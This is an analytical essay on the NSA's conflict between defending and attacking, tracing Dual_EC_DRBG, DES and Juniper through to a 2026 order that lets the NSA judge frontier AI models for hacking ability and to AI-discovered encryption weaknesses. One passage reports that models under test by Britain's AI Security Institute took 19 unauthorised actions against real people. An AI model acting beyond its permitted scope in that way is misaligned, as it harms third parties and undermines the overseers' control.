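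Another document in the same story describes a case closer to that of an AI developer reporting to the NSA. The agency's Commercial Solutions Center invited encryption companies to present their products, with the goal of improving American cybersecurity. The document suggests that the NSA's hacking division used the same programme to build relationships with particular companies and insert vulnerabilities into security products. If so, the agency made attacks easier through a programme that companies had joined for defensive reasons.

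The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the agencies "would not be doing [their] job" if they didn't try to counter adversaries' encryption, but it did not address the standard.

Within days, NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of its revised standard, citing its own evaluation and a "lack of public confidence", according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

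The evidence for the reported payment to RSA is weaker. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, cited two unnamed sources familiar with a $10 million contract under which RSA made the generator the default in BSAFE. The reported sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Several current and former employees said government officials had misled RSA by presenting the generator as a security advance.

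RSA denied that it had ever intended to weaken its products. It said it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in improving encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgement after 2007. It did not deny receiving the money. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote on the university's CITP blog that RSA probably didn't know about the flaw when it signed, but that this did not explain why it kept the generator as the default for six years after the public warning.

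### The evidence about intent

The mathematics proves that whoever made the points could have kept a back door. The emails and NIST's own account establish that the NSA supplied the points and discouraged a safer way of making them. The claim that the NSA kept d is an inference, since nobody has published the number and no public record shows the agency using it to read a particular message.

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive side until 2011, offered an innocent explanation in a 2014 talk. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and that he had told NIST to let others use any points they liked. This could explain why the NSA wanted its existing devices certified, but not why Johnson was told to keep quiet about a safer Q or, if Menn's sources are right, why the agency would pay RSA to make the generator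 the default. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, later called the agency's support for the generator regrettable, as LinuxSecurity reported, but he was not admitting to a back door.

Experts who reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 disagreed. Felten, who gave weight to the leaked Snowden documents, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Steve Lipner of Microsoft, who treated the Snowden allegations as unconfirmed and concentrated on NIST's procedures, saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Felten's conclusion is better supported, because several decisions all preserved the weakness, and each would need a separate innocent explanation.

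### Juniper and the risk from other attackers

A defender of the NSA could argue that a back door like this is safer than a secret software flaw. Nobody should be able to calculate d, so the yearly rediscovery rate r is close to zero. But Felten, who called a back door that only the NSA could use a "pure trapdoor", did not think Dual_EC_DRBG was one. Somebody could steal d, as the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue, or replace Q.

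In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper announced that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which companies and governments use to protect traffic between offices. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that one of the changes let an eavesdropper decrypt this traffic. The devices already contained a generator based on Dual_EC_DRBG when the attackers altered the code in 2012, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2015). The attackers therefore only had to change a few constants in the existing back door instead of writing their own. They replaced the constant Q, and Juniper's patch changed it back, as CIO reported.

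Juniper's original Q was not the NSA's, so the case is not evidence that anyone stole the NSA's secret number. The company had said that a second generator would scramble the output, but a programming error kept that generator from running. The case does show that a generator with room for a back door is useful to anyone who can alter the code.

Bloomberg News, relying largely on unnamed sources, reported in 2021 that the attackers were a Chinese state-backed group and that Juniper had included the generator because the Pentagon, a customer, wanted it. In 2020, Senator Wyden's office told Reuters that the NSA had once described a "lessons learned" report on the Juniper case but now said it could not find the report.

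### What the affair cost NIST and the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review its encryption work. The committee brought in seven experts, whose individual reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, Felten, found that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA", partly because NIST had no elliptic curve experts on staff at the time. NIST's records were also so poor that it had difficulty reconstructing its own decisions.

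According to a NIST employee's summary, relayed by Felten, NIST's mistake was to ask whether it thought there was a back door instead of whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. To answer the first question, NIST had to judge the NSA's honesty. It could have avoided that judgment by generating new points in a public ceremony, which would have protected users whatever the NSA intended.

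The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and keep taking the NSA's advice, but be able to reject it. It also asked NIST's leaders to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA where that requirement hindered independent work. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, described the changes NIST was making. NIST would name NSA employees as co-authors of standards they had helped write, whereas some earlier documents had only thanked them. It would also put any NSA algorithm through public analysis and answer every formal comment in public. Kelsey thought these rules mostly wouldn't be enough to stop another Dual_EC_DRBG, and put more hope in independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture. NIST finished the revised procedures in March 2016, according to its website.

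Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST soon became a largely trusted source of international standards again, and that no credible rival had emerged almost a decade later. The lack of a rival makes the recovery harder to interpret, since companies need common standards and may use NIST's without fully trusting it. But cryptographers from many countries chose to take part in NIST's next big project, on encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Felten had noticed in 2014 that cryptographers generally believed NIST had not knowingly allowed a back door.

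The NSA also designed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power, and proposed them to ISO. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected the agency of promoting ciphers that it knew how to break. Several cited the Snowden documents. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 ISO's encryption committee rejected the rest. Distrust was one reason, but some delegates also thought that the NSA had explained its design choices badly. A different ISO group later accepted both ciphers for radio tags. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions, so the committee may have rejected two good ciphers.

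### DES, where the NSA's advice helped

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST's predecessor adopted in the 1970s, shows why refusing all of the NSA's advice would be a mistake. IBM designed the cipher, and the NSA advised on changes. The final version had a key of only 56 bits and unexplained changes to its S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that both were meant to help the NSA break the cipher.

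They were wrong about the altered S-boxes, which turned out to resist differential cryptanalysis well. This attack compares how small differences between messages affect their encrypted forms. Academic researchers published it around 1990, but IBM's designers had known of it in the 1970s, and one of them later wrote that they had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

The critics were right to worry about the key's length. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used 128 bits. Felten wrote that the NSA had argued for cutting the key from a proposed 64 bits to 56, which made it 256 times easier to guess, and that he knew of no technical justification. Lipner noted that a shorter key made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation,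 a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

The NSA thus helped protect DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people knew about, but left it open to anyone who could afford enough computers. Keeping the attack secret also left users of other ciphers at risk. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, proved very weak against it. The US government could likewise choose to protect only its own systems from the encryption weaknesses that AI developers reported to it in 2026.

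### Public trust

Surveys suggest that the 2013 disclosures troubled the American public less than they troubled cryptographers. The Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans had a favourable view of the NSA in October 2013 and 51% in January 2015. Both surveys came after the first disclosures, so they can't show how much opinion had already fallen. Opinion abroad changed more. The share of Germans who thought the US government respected Americans' personal freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014. The news that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone probably contributed more to this fall than Dual_EC_DRBG did.

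Pew reported in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so, and a median of 53% trusted the European Union.

These polls are weak evidence about whether a dual-mission agency would misuse an AI developer's report. Respondents may have taken "the United States" to mean Congress, the Commerce Department or the NSA, and people may doubt a regulator because they think it is slow or too close to industry. Pew also surveyed the general public, while only a few people at each company decide whether to report a dangerous model. Those people may have more in common with the cryptographers at ISO, who knew the history of Dual_EC_DRBG and voted with it in mind.

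## The 2026 US order giving the NSA a role in judging frontier models

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 deals with the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. Under the order, the NSA's director makes a central decision about these models and other officials advise. The NSA had an advisory role on encryption standards, where NIST made the final decision.

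### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework for working with developers. The agencies had to consult NIST and several White House officials.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a threshold counts as a covered frontier model. Some secrecy is justified because, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out, attackers could use a detailed public benchmark to improve their own systems. But secrecy also prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether the government treats every company the same way.

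The order is unclear about who decides what. Section 3 requires the three agencies to determine the threshold and to share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. It then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". DiMolfetta took this to mean deciding which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) took it to mean both setting the standard and applying it, and objected that nobody outside could catch errors. Senator Ted Budd (2026) took it to mean deciding when to share the assessments. The most literal reading is that the director sets the threshold, since that is the only thing the previous sentence requires anyone to "determine".

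On any of these readings, General Rudd, who also runs Cyber Command, makes an important decision. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The order does not require him to consult the Commerce Department, and it does not mention CAISI.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so they can protect critical infrastructure.

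The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The government therefore gets the model before most defenders do. For up to a month, NSA analysts could search for flaws with a tool that the software's makers don't have. The organisations with early access to Mythos each found an average of about 100 serious flaws per month. That is only a rough guide to what the NSA could find, because those organisations were working on software they knew well, and the NSA may have far more computing power.

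The order also rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence for releasing models, so a developer can legally refuse to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Neither event was an application of the framework, which wasn't ready yet. But both affect the bargaining over its terms, because a developer that fears losing the right to sell its model will find it hard to insist on conditions.

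### The missing purpose limit

Neither section 3 nor the rest of the order restricts what the NSA may do with a model it receives, or with what it learns by testing one. The order's policy statement is mostly about protecting computer systems and American inventions, but it also includes the aim to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities". An agency that used a tested model to break into a foreign network could say it was pursuing this aim. The closing provisions preserve every power that agencies already have by law, which for the NSA includes foreign spying.

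The best place for a purpose limit is the clause on access, which allows for requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use, and nondisclosure". Most of these protect the developer from leaks and theft. Under "use", the government and a developer could agree that officials may use the model only to decide whether it is covered and to prepare defences. But the word could also mean something much narrower, such as a ban on copying the model or training another one on its answers. The order leaves this to the framework.

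The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to contain the use and nondisclosure terms, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

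The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on a White House meeting of 4 August. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, which developers don't let others download. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access. Officials from various agencies, rather than a single office, would carry out the review, which could reduce the NSA's influence.

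None of these reported provisions limits what the NSA may use the models for. An analyst could work in a secure room, with everything logged, and still use a model to look for ways to hack a foreign ministry. The logs could help enforce a limit on use if someone outside the NSA read them, but the accounts don't mention an outside reader.

A well-written use term could easily end the government's access to the model after 30 days. It could also require the agency to report any flaws it found to the makers of the affected software, although a nondisclosure agreement without that requirement might take the flaws out of the VEP. A contract can do least about what analysts learn, because those who have watched a model break into a type of device will remember it when their agency decides what to buy.

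Enforcement would also be difficult. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government under it. A signed agreement might give the developer such a right, but it would not give one to the clinics and households whose routers have the flaw. A developer that hopes to sell to the agency also has a reason not to complain. Lawyers writing on Mondaq advised developers to examine closely what they would share and who would receive it before joining. For now, the public cannot tell whether the NSA has accepted any purpose limit.

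### The NSA's interest in the same models

Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". Its stated goal is "technological overmatch", a clear lead over adversaries. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

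The memorandum also gives the NSA defensive work. The NSA and other agencies are to help willing companies protect their models from theft, share intelligence about threats and run joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The NSA must also propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. So the same companies may deal with the NSA as a judge of their models, a customer and a source of help with their security.

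Some of the memorandum's contract rules could undermine a purpose limit. Agencies must prevent companies from switching off, or changing without permission, any AI system that the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore drop a company as a supplier and continue to test its models. A promise to use a model only for testing would not conflict with these rules, because nobody depends on a model still being tested. But the promise might mean little once the agency had bought the same model on terms that gave the developer no control over it.

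The memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and the law. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to do so. These protections also mainly concern Americans' rights, so spying on a foreign network through a secret software flaw may violate none of them.

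Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on the record in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, adding, "we're going to take advantage of that". DiMolfetta cautioned that "access" could mean several things, from using a model through the company's own service to testing it on classified networks. Kosiba did not name any company or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model under the order.

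The evidence that the NSA uses Mythos comes from unnamed people. In May, several people familiar with the matter said the agency was testing the model, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). In June, the *Financial Times* cited two people who said about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The two people said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Paganini (2026) noted in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the software.

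The *New York Times* gave a more cautious description in August. Current and former officials told the paper that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

These reports are fairly good evidence that the NSA is interested in using Mythos for offence, because three news organisations reached similar conclusions over several months. But they may have shared some sources, and they don't agree on how far the work has gone. Testing whether a model can find a weakness in a Chinese network is a step towards breaking in, but an agency might stop there. The reported testing also began before the order existed, so it isn't evidence that the NSA exploited anything it received under section 3.

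The interest extends beyond one agency and one model. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. In August another presidential memorandum created a programme that lets private companies, under government control, hack foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude the use of AI.

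### The contest between Commerce and the intelligence agencies

Before the order, the NSA was not the obvious choice for this role, because CAISI already had testing agreements with developers and had been adding staff and equipment since 2024. But the White House was exerting more control over CAISI. In April it removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

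In May the *Washington Post* reported that the national cyber director had proposed putting an evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that Commerce officials were resisting. One of its sources called the dispute a "knife fight", a phrase Uren (2026) used in the title of *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. On 8 May CAISI took down a web page announcing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The removal is documented, but the explanation that it was due to "sensitivity" at the White House comes from the *Post*'s unnamed sources.

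The order divided the work among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA rather than creating the proposed centre in ODNI. It also gave the NSA's director the job of determining which models are covered. Commerce therefore lost more than the intelligence agencies did.

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, which had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Transformer later stated as fact that the administration had stopped publication in June. It also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CAISI was still testing models. Neither account cites a written instruction, and it is not publicly known who gave the instruction or whether it covered every kind of report.

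Budd, a Republican, responded on 26 June with a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not object to its involvement. He asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and that the government let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and cited CAISI's work warning American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

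The halt did not last, at least for some subjects. A NIST list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute. In October CAISI and the NSA were among the agencies that published advice on preparing for AI incidents, according to the NSA. By then the government had renamed CAISI, but its new NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

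These publications concern Chinese models and general practice. It is unclear whether CAISI can again publish its pre-release findings on American models. Those findings matter most to a developer that has reported a dangerous ability, because they could show outsiders what the government knew and when.

Some politicians and at least one developer want a civilian agency in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to create one set of federal rules under civilian leadership, said that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In June, OpenAI published a plan to strengthen CAISI and make it the government's main institution for frontier AI (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI may distrust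 the NSA, but it may also prefer a small agency with no power to compel it. The plan would also override state AI laws, so security was not its only aim.

### The argument for the NSA as judge

The case for the NSA's role rests on its expertise, clearances, knowledge of adversaries and need for good tools. These are reasons to involve the NSA in some way, but it is less clear that they justify letting it judge the models, since it could instead advise whoever does or buy the models itself.

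The NSA's staff break into well-defended networks, so they can tell a model that can only solve hacking exercises from one that could threaten a power company. Uren argued that intelligence agencies should take part in testing for this reason, but should not be in charge of it, because AI also raises dangers the NSA knows less about, such as help with biological weapons. That objection is weaker for section 3, which covers only hacking. A better objection is that the people who know most about attacks work for the organisation that wants to carry them out. NIST relied on the NSA's expertise in the same way when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG.

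A civilian agency can build expertise if it has the money. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, which has about $15 million this year. The institute's interim director used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, so the institute can draw on intelligence experience without giving GCHQ the decision about models.

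Clearances matter because a realistic benchmark may contain secret attack methods, and because an unreleased model must be protected from theft. The NSA has cleared staff and secure buildings. Civilian testers have had trouble with containment. In July, models that the British institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reported. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. This supports stricter containment more than it supports testing by the NSA, since the public has no record of how safely the NSA runs its own tests.

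Other bodies can also handle secrets. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the benchmark, noting that they already have secure facilities. These centres are financially independent of AI developers, but they work for the Pentagon, which makes them less suitable for checking whether its interest in offence has influenced the result. Secrecy makes that influence harder to detect. If the NSA set the threshold to suit its own plans, developers and the public could not compare the threshold with the evidence.

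Knowledge of adversaries may be the strongest of the four. Judging how dangerous a model is requires knowing what hostile states can already do. A model that can break into a certain kind of router adds little danger if Chinese hackers have been doing so for years, and the NSA is more likely than CAISI to know that. Kosiba has warned that China poses a threat "in every domain", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* (2026). The NSA could share what it knows about adversaries with a civilian judge, as intelligence agencies regularly do with other officials, though it might have to leave out details that would expose a source. The judge would then be somewhat less informed but would have no stake in the answer. An agency that sees itself in a race with China also has a reason to value quick access to a model over quick repair of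 the flaws the model finds.

Supporters argue most forcefully that the NSA needs good tools. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One reported. Defenders of the NSA's use of Mythos argue that America's adversaries will use such tools too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described how dependent the agencies have become on models they did not build and "cannot replicate" (Nguyen, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). Because of this dependence, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls.

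All of this may justify the NSA buying the models early, but not having it judge them. The more the NSA needs the models, the larger its stake in the decision. Himes himself said that the Commerce Department should have a role.

The NSA's conflict of interest is more serious once it has a model than when the director decides which models are covered. A defender of the order could reasonably argue that the conflict does little harm in that decision, because an agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low so that developers offer it more models, and a threshold that is too low errs on the side of caution. Once the NSA has the model, its offensive side has reasons to use the full 30 days, to withhold some of the flaws the model finds, and to prefer a short list of trusted partners, because every partner with the model may find and repair a flaw that the agency would like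 to use.

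## Encryption weaknesses found by AI and reported to the US government in 2026

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The NSA advises the government on encryption and also breaks codes for it, so the reports were useful to both missions.

### The public record from 2 to 5 December

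The companies have not said exactly when they found the weaknesses. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they wrote only that researchers at each company had found them separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses and then worked with the government on what to disclose and when.

The public first heard about the findings on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies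 backed the call to migrate. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, an academic who has worked on mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

The NSA did not name the companies, but the *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were involved, and the companies confirmed it two days later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The centre is part of GCHQ, which, like the NSA, has a dual mission.

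The government was pushing for migration before December. An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A company can move faster than a government, but the change of plan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic both took the findings seriously.

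### What the weaknesses appear to affect

Most encrypted connections begin with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a network that anyone can watch. Many use elliptic curves, the same kind of mathematics as Dual_EC_DRBG:

1. Both computers know a public point P. The first computer picks a secret number a and sends aP.
2. The second computer picks a secret number b and sends bP.
3. Each computer multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. Both get abP, from which they make the key.

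An eavesdropper sees P, aP and bP. Anyone who can find a from P and aP can calculate the key and read the conversation. On a curve with 256-bit numbers, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long an imaginary machine that does a billion billion steps per second would need for that method, and for two hypothetical attacks that take fewer steps.

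| Steps needed | Time for one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best published method) | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (illustration) | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ (illustration) | 14 days |

Cryptographers would call the curve broken in both of the illustrations, but only the last attack would let anyone read a message.

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected algorithms. The best-known guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's encryption library. He studied the guidance the NSA issued with its warning and concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). These include Curve25519 and P-256, a NIST standard. He thought the larger curve P-384 and RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, might be good enough for now.

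The guidance is weaker evidence than it looks. It told operators to remove several methods that the NSA does not approve for government use. But as Matishak and Martin pointed out, it did not describe any of them as broken, and national security systems were already not supposed to be using them. The NSA may have been repeating its existing list.

Other evidence points to elliptic curves. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. In a post reproduced by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He may have included RSA out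 of caution, since the *Financial Times* reportedly found that it was not affected. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, a post on the blog int08h (2026), answers the question of how badly P-256 was affected with "No idea".

The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The two main standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattices. It thought the research had no practical consequences for current systems, but the results lowered its long-term confidence in some of them. A group of outside cryptographers found the work interesting but did not consider it a threat to encryption in use, and NIST remained confident in its standards.

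After Dual_EC_DRBG, people may wonder whether the NSA is steering them towards encryption that it can break. The agency requires the same two standards for the US government's classified networks, which is some reassurance but not conclusive, because the NSA also wanted to keep using Dual_EC_DRBG itself. It is more reassuring that many cryptographers outside the United States helped develop and test the new standards.

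P-256 had been suspected of containing a back door because the NSA supplied the seeds, the numbers from which NIST's curves were generated. Cook (2026) wrote in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that work by Anthropic researchers in October had removed this suspicion. The companies also describe the new weaknesses as part of the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed". So there is no good reason to think the NSA planted them, although it might have known about them.

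### Traffic that can be decrypted later

A software patch closes a flaw on every computer that installs it, but migrating to new encryption protects only messages sent afterwards. Anyone who recorded the public values aP and bP along with an earlier encrypted conversation can keep the recording and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical.

A message's encryption has to hold for as long as the message must stay secret. A medical record sent in 2029 that should stay private for 30 years needs its encryption to hold until 2059. Faster migration reduces the number of records sent under the old encryption, but nobody can recall the ones already sent.

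The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA can do the same. Its 2009 rules for one surveillance programme, which the *Guardian* published in 2013, let it keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for code-breaking.

An attack that needs a lot of computing power would suit a spy agency better than criminals. Modern systems usually create a new key for each connection, so an eavesdropper may have to repeat much of the work for each conversation. A spy agency could choose a few valuable recordings from its archive to decrypt. If the weakness makes this practical, the NSA could warn everyone to switch to different encryption and still read foreign messages sent years before the warning.

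### The reported request to pause research

On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the extract in int08h. Three days later the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work because the NSA wanted them to.

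On 6 December, Axios published a fuller account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

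VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slowed them down. He said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the voluntary testing programme set up by the June order is only part of the NSA's influence over developers. But he did not name the models, describe his sources or say whether the NSA had made these decisions. He approved of the policy overall, so he had no obvious reason to make it look sinister.

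Reuters added details the same day, in a story republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had also paused its research at the NSA's request, in November. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. According to both, the NSA was considering three further restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
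- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant finding in AI code-breaking.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA's legal authority to impose them is also unclear, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026). The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

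A "first look" would make the conflict of interest worse, because the NSA would at first be the only body outside the company that knew about a weakness. The Reuters story mentions no limit on what the agency could do with the information during that time. A clearance rule could also stop researchers from warning anyone else, because their results might become classified.

The evidence for the pause is fairly strong. Four news organisations reported it, or something close to it, within a week (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*), though they may have shared sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming government control on the record when he told a podcast that the government had correctly taken for itself the decision about "who sees what when" in this research. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument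 that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to include this argument if nobody had suggested slowing down.

The extent of the pause is less certain. Anthropic published its lattice research on 30 November, when its cryptography work had supposedly been on hold for weeks. It may have finished the research before the pause, or the pause may have covered only some subjects. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

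The NSA responded on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The response does not contradict the main claim, because a company can stop one kind of mathematical research and continue to develop AI at full speed.

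### Mitigation or exploitation

If the NSA wanted to mitigate the weaknesses by getting people to adopt safe encryption before an enemy learned how to exploit them, it would have kept the methods secret, involved agencies that do not spy, and warned the public before anyone attacked. If it wanted to exploit the weaknesses by reading traffic protected by the old encryption for as long as it could, it would have delayed the warning, protected the government's own systems first, given everyone else vague advice, and tried to stop others from finding or publishing the same weaknesses.

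Much of what happened is consistent with both defensive and offensive motives. Publishing the methods would have helped hostile states, but it would also have pushed users to migrate faster. A pause in research makes it harder for China to steal a working attack, but it also helps the NSA keep one for itself. The months between the first private talks and the public warning may have gone into checking difficult mathematics and preparing guidance, or into using the weaknesses. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because the companies may have discussed general progress in the summer and reported specific weaknesses only later.

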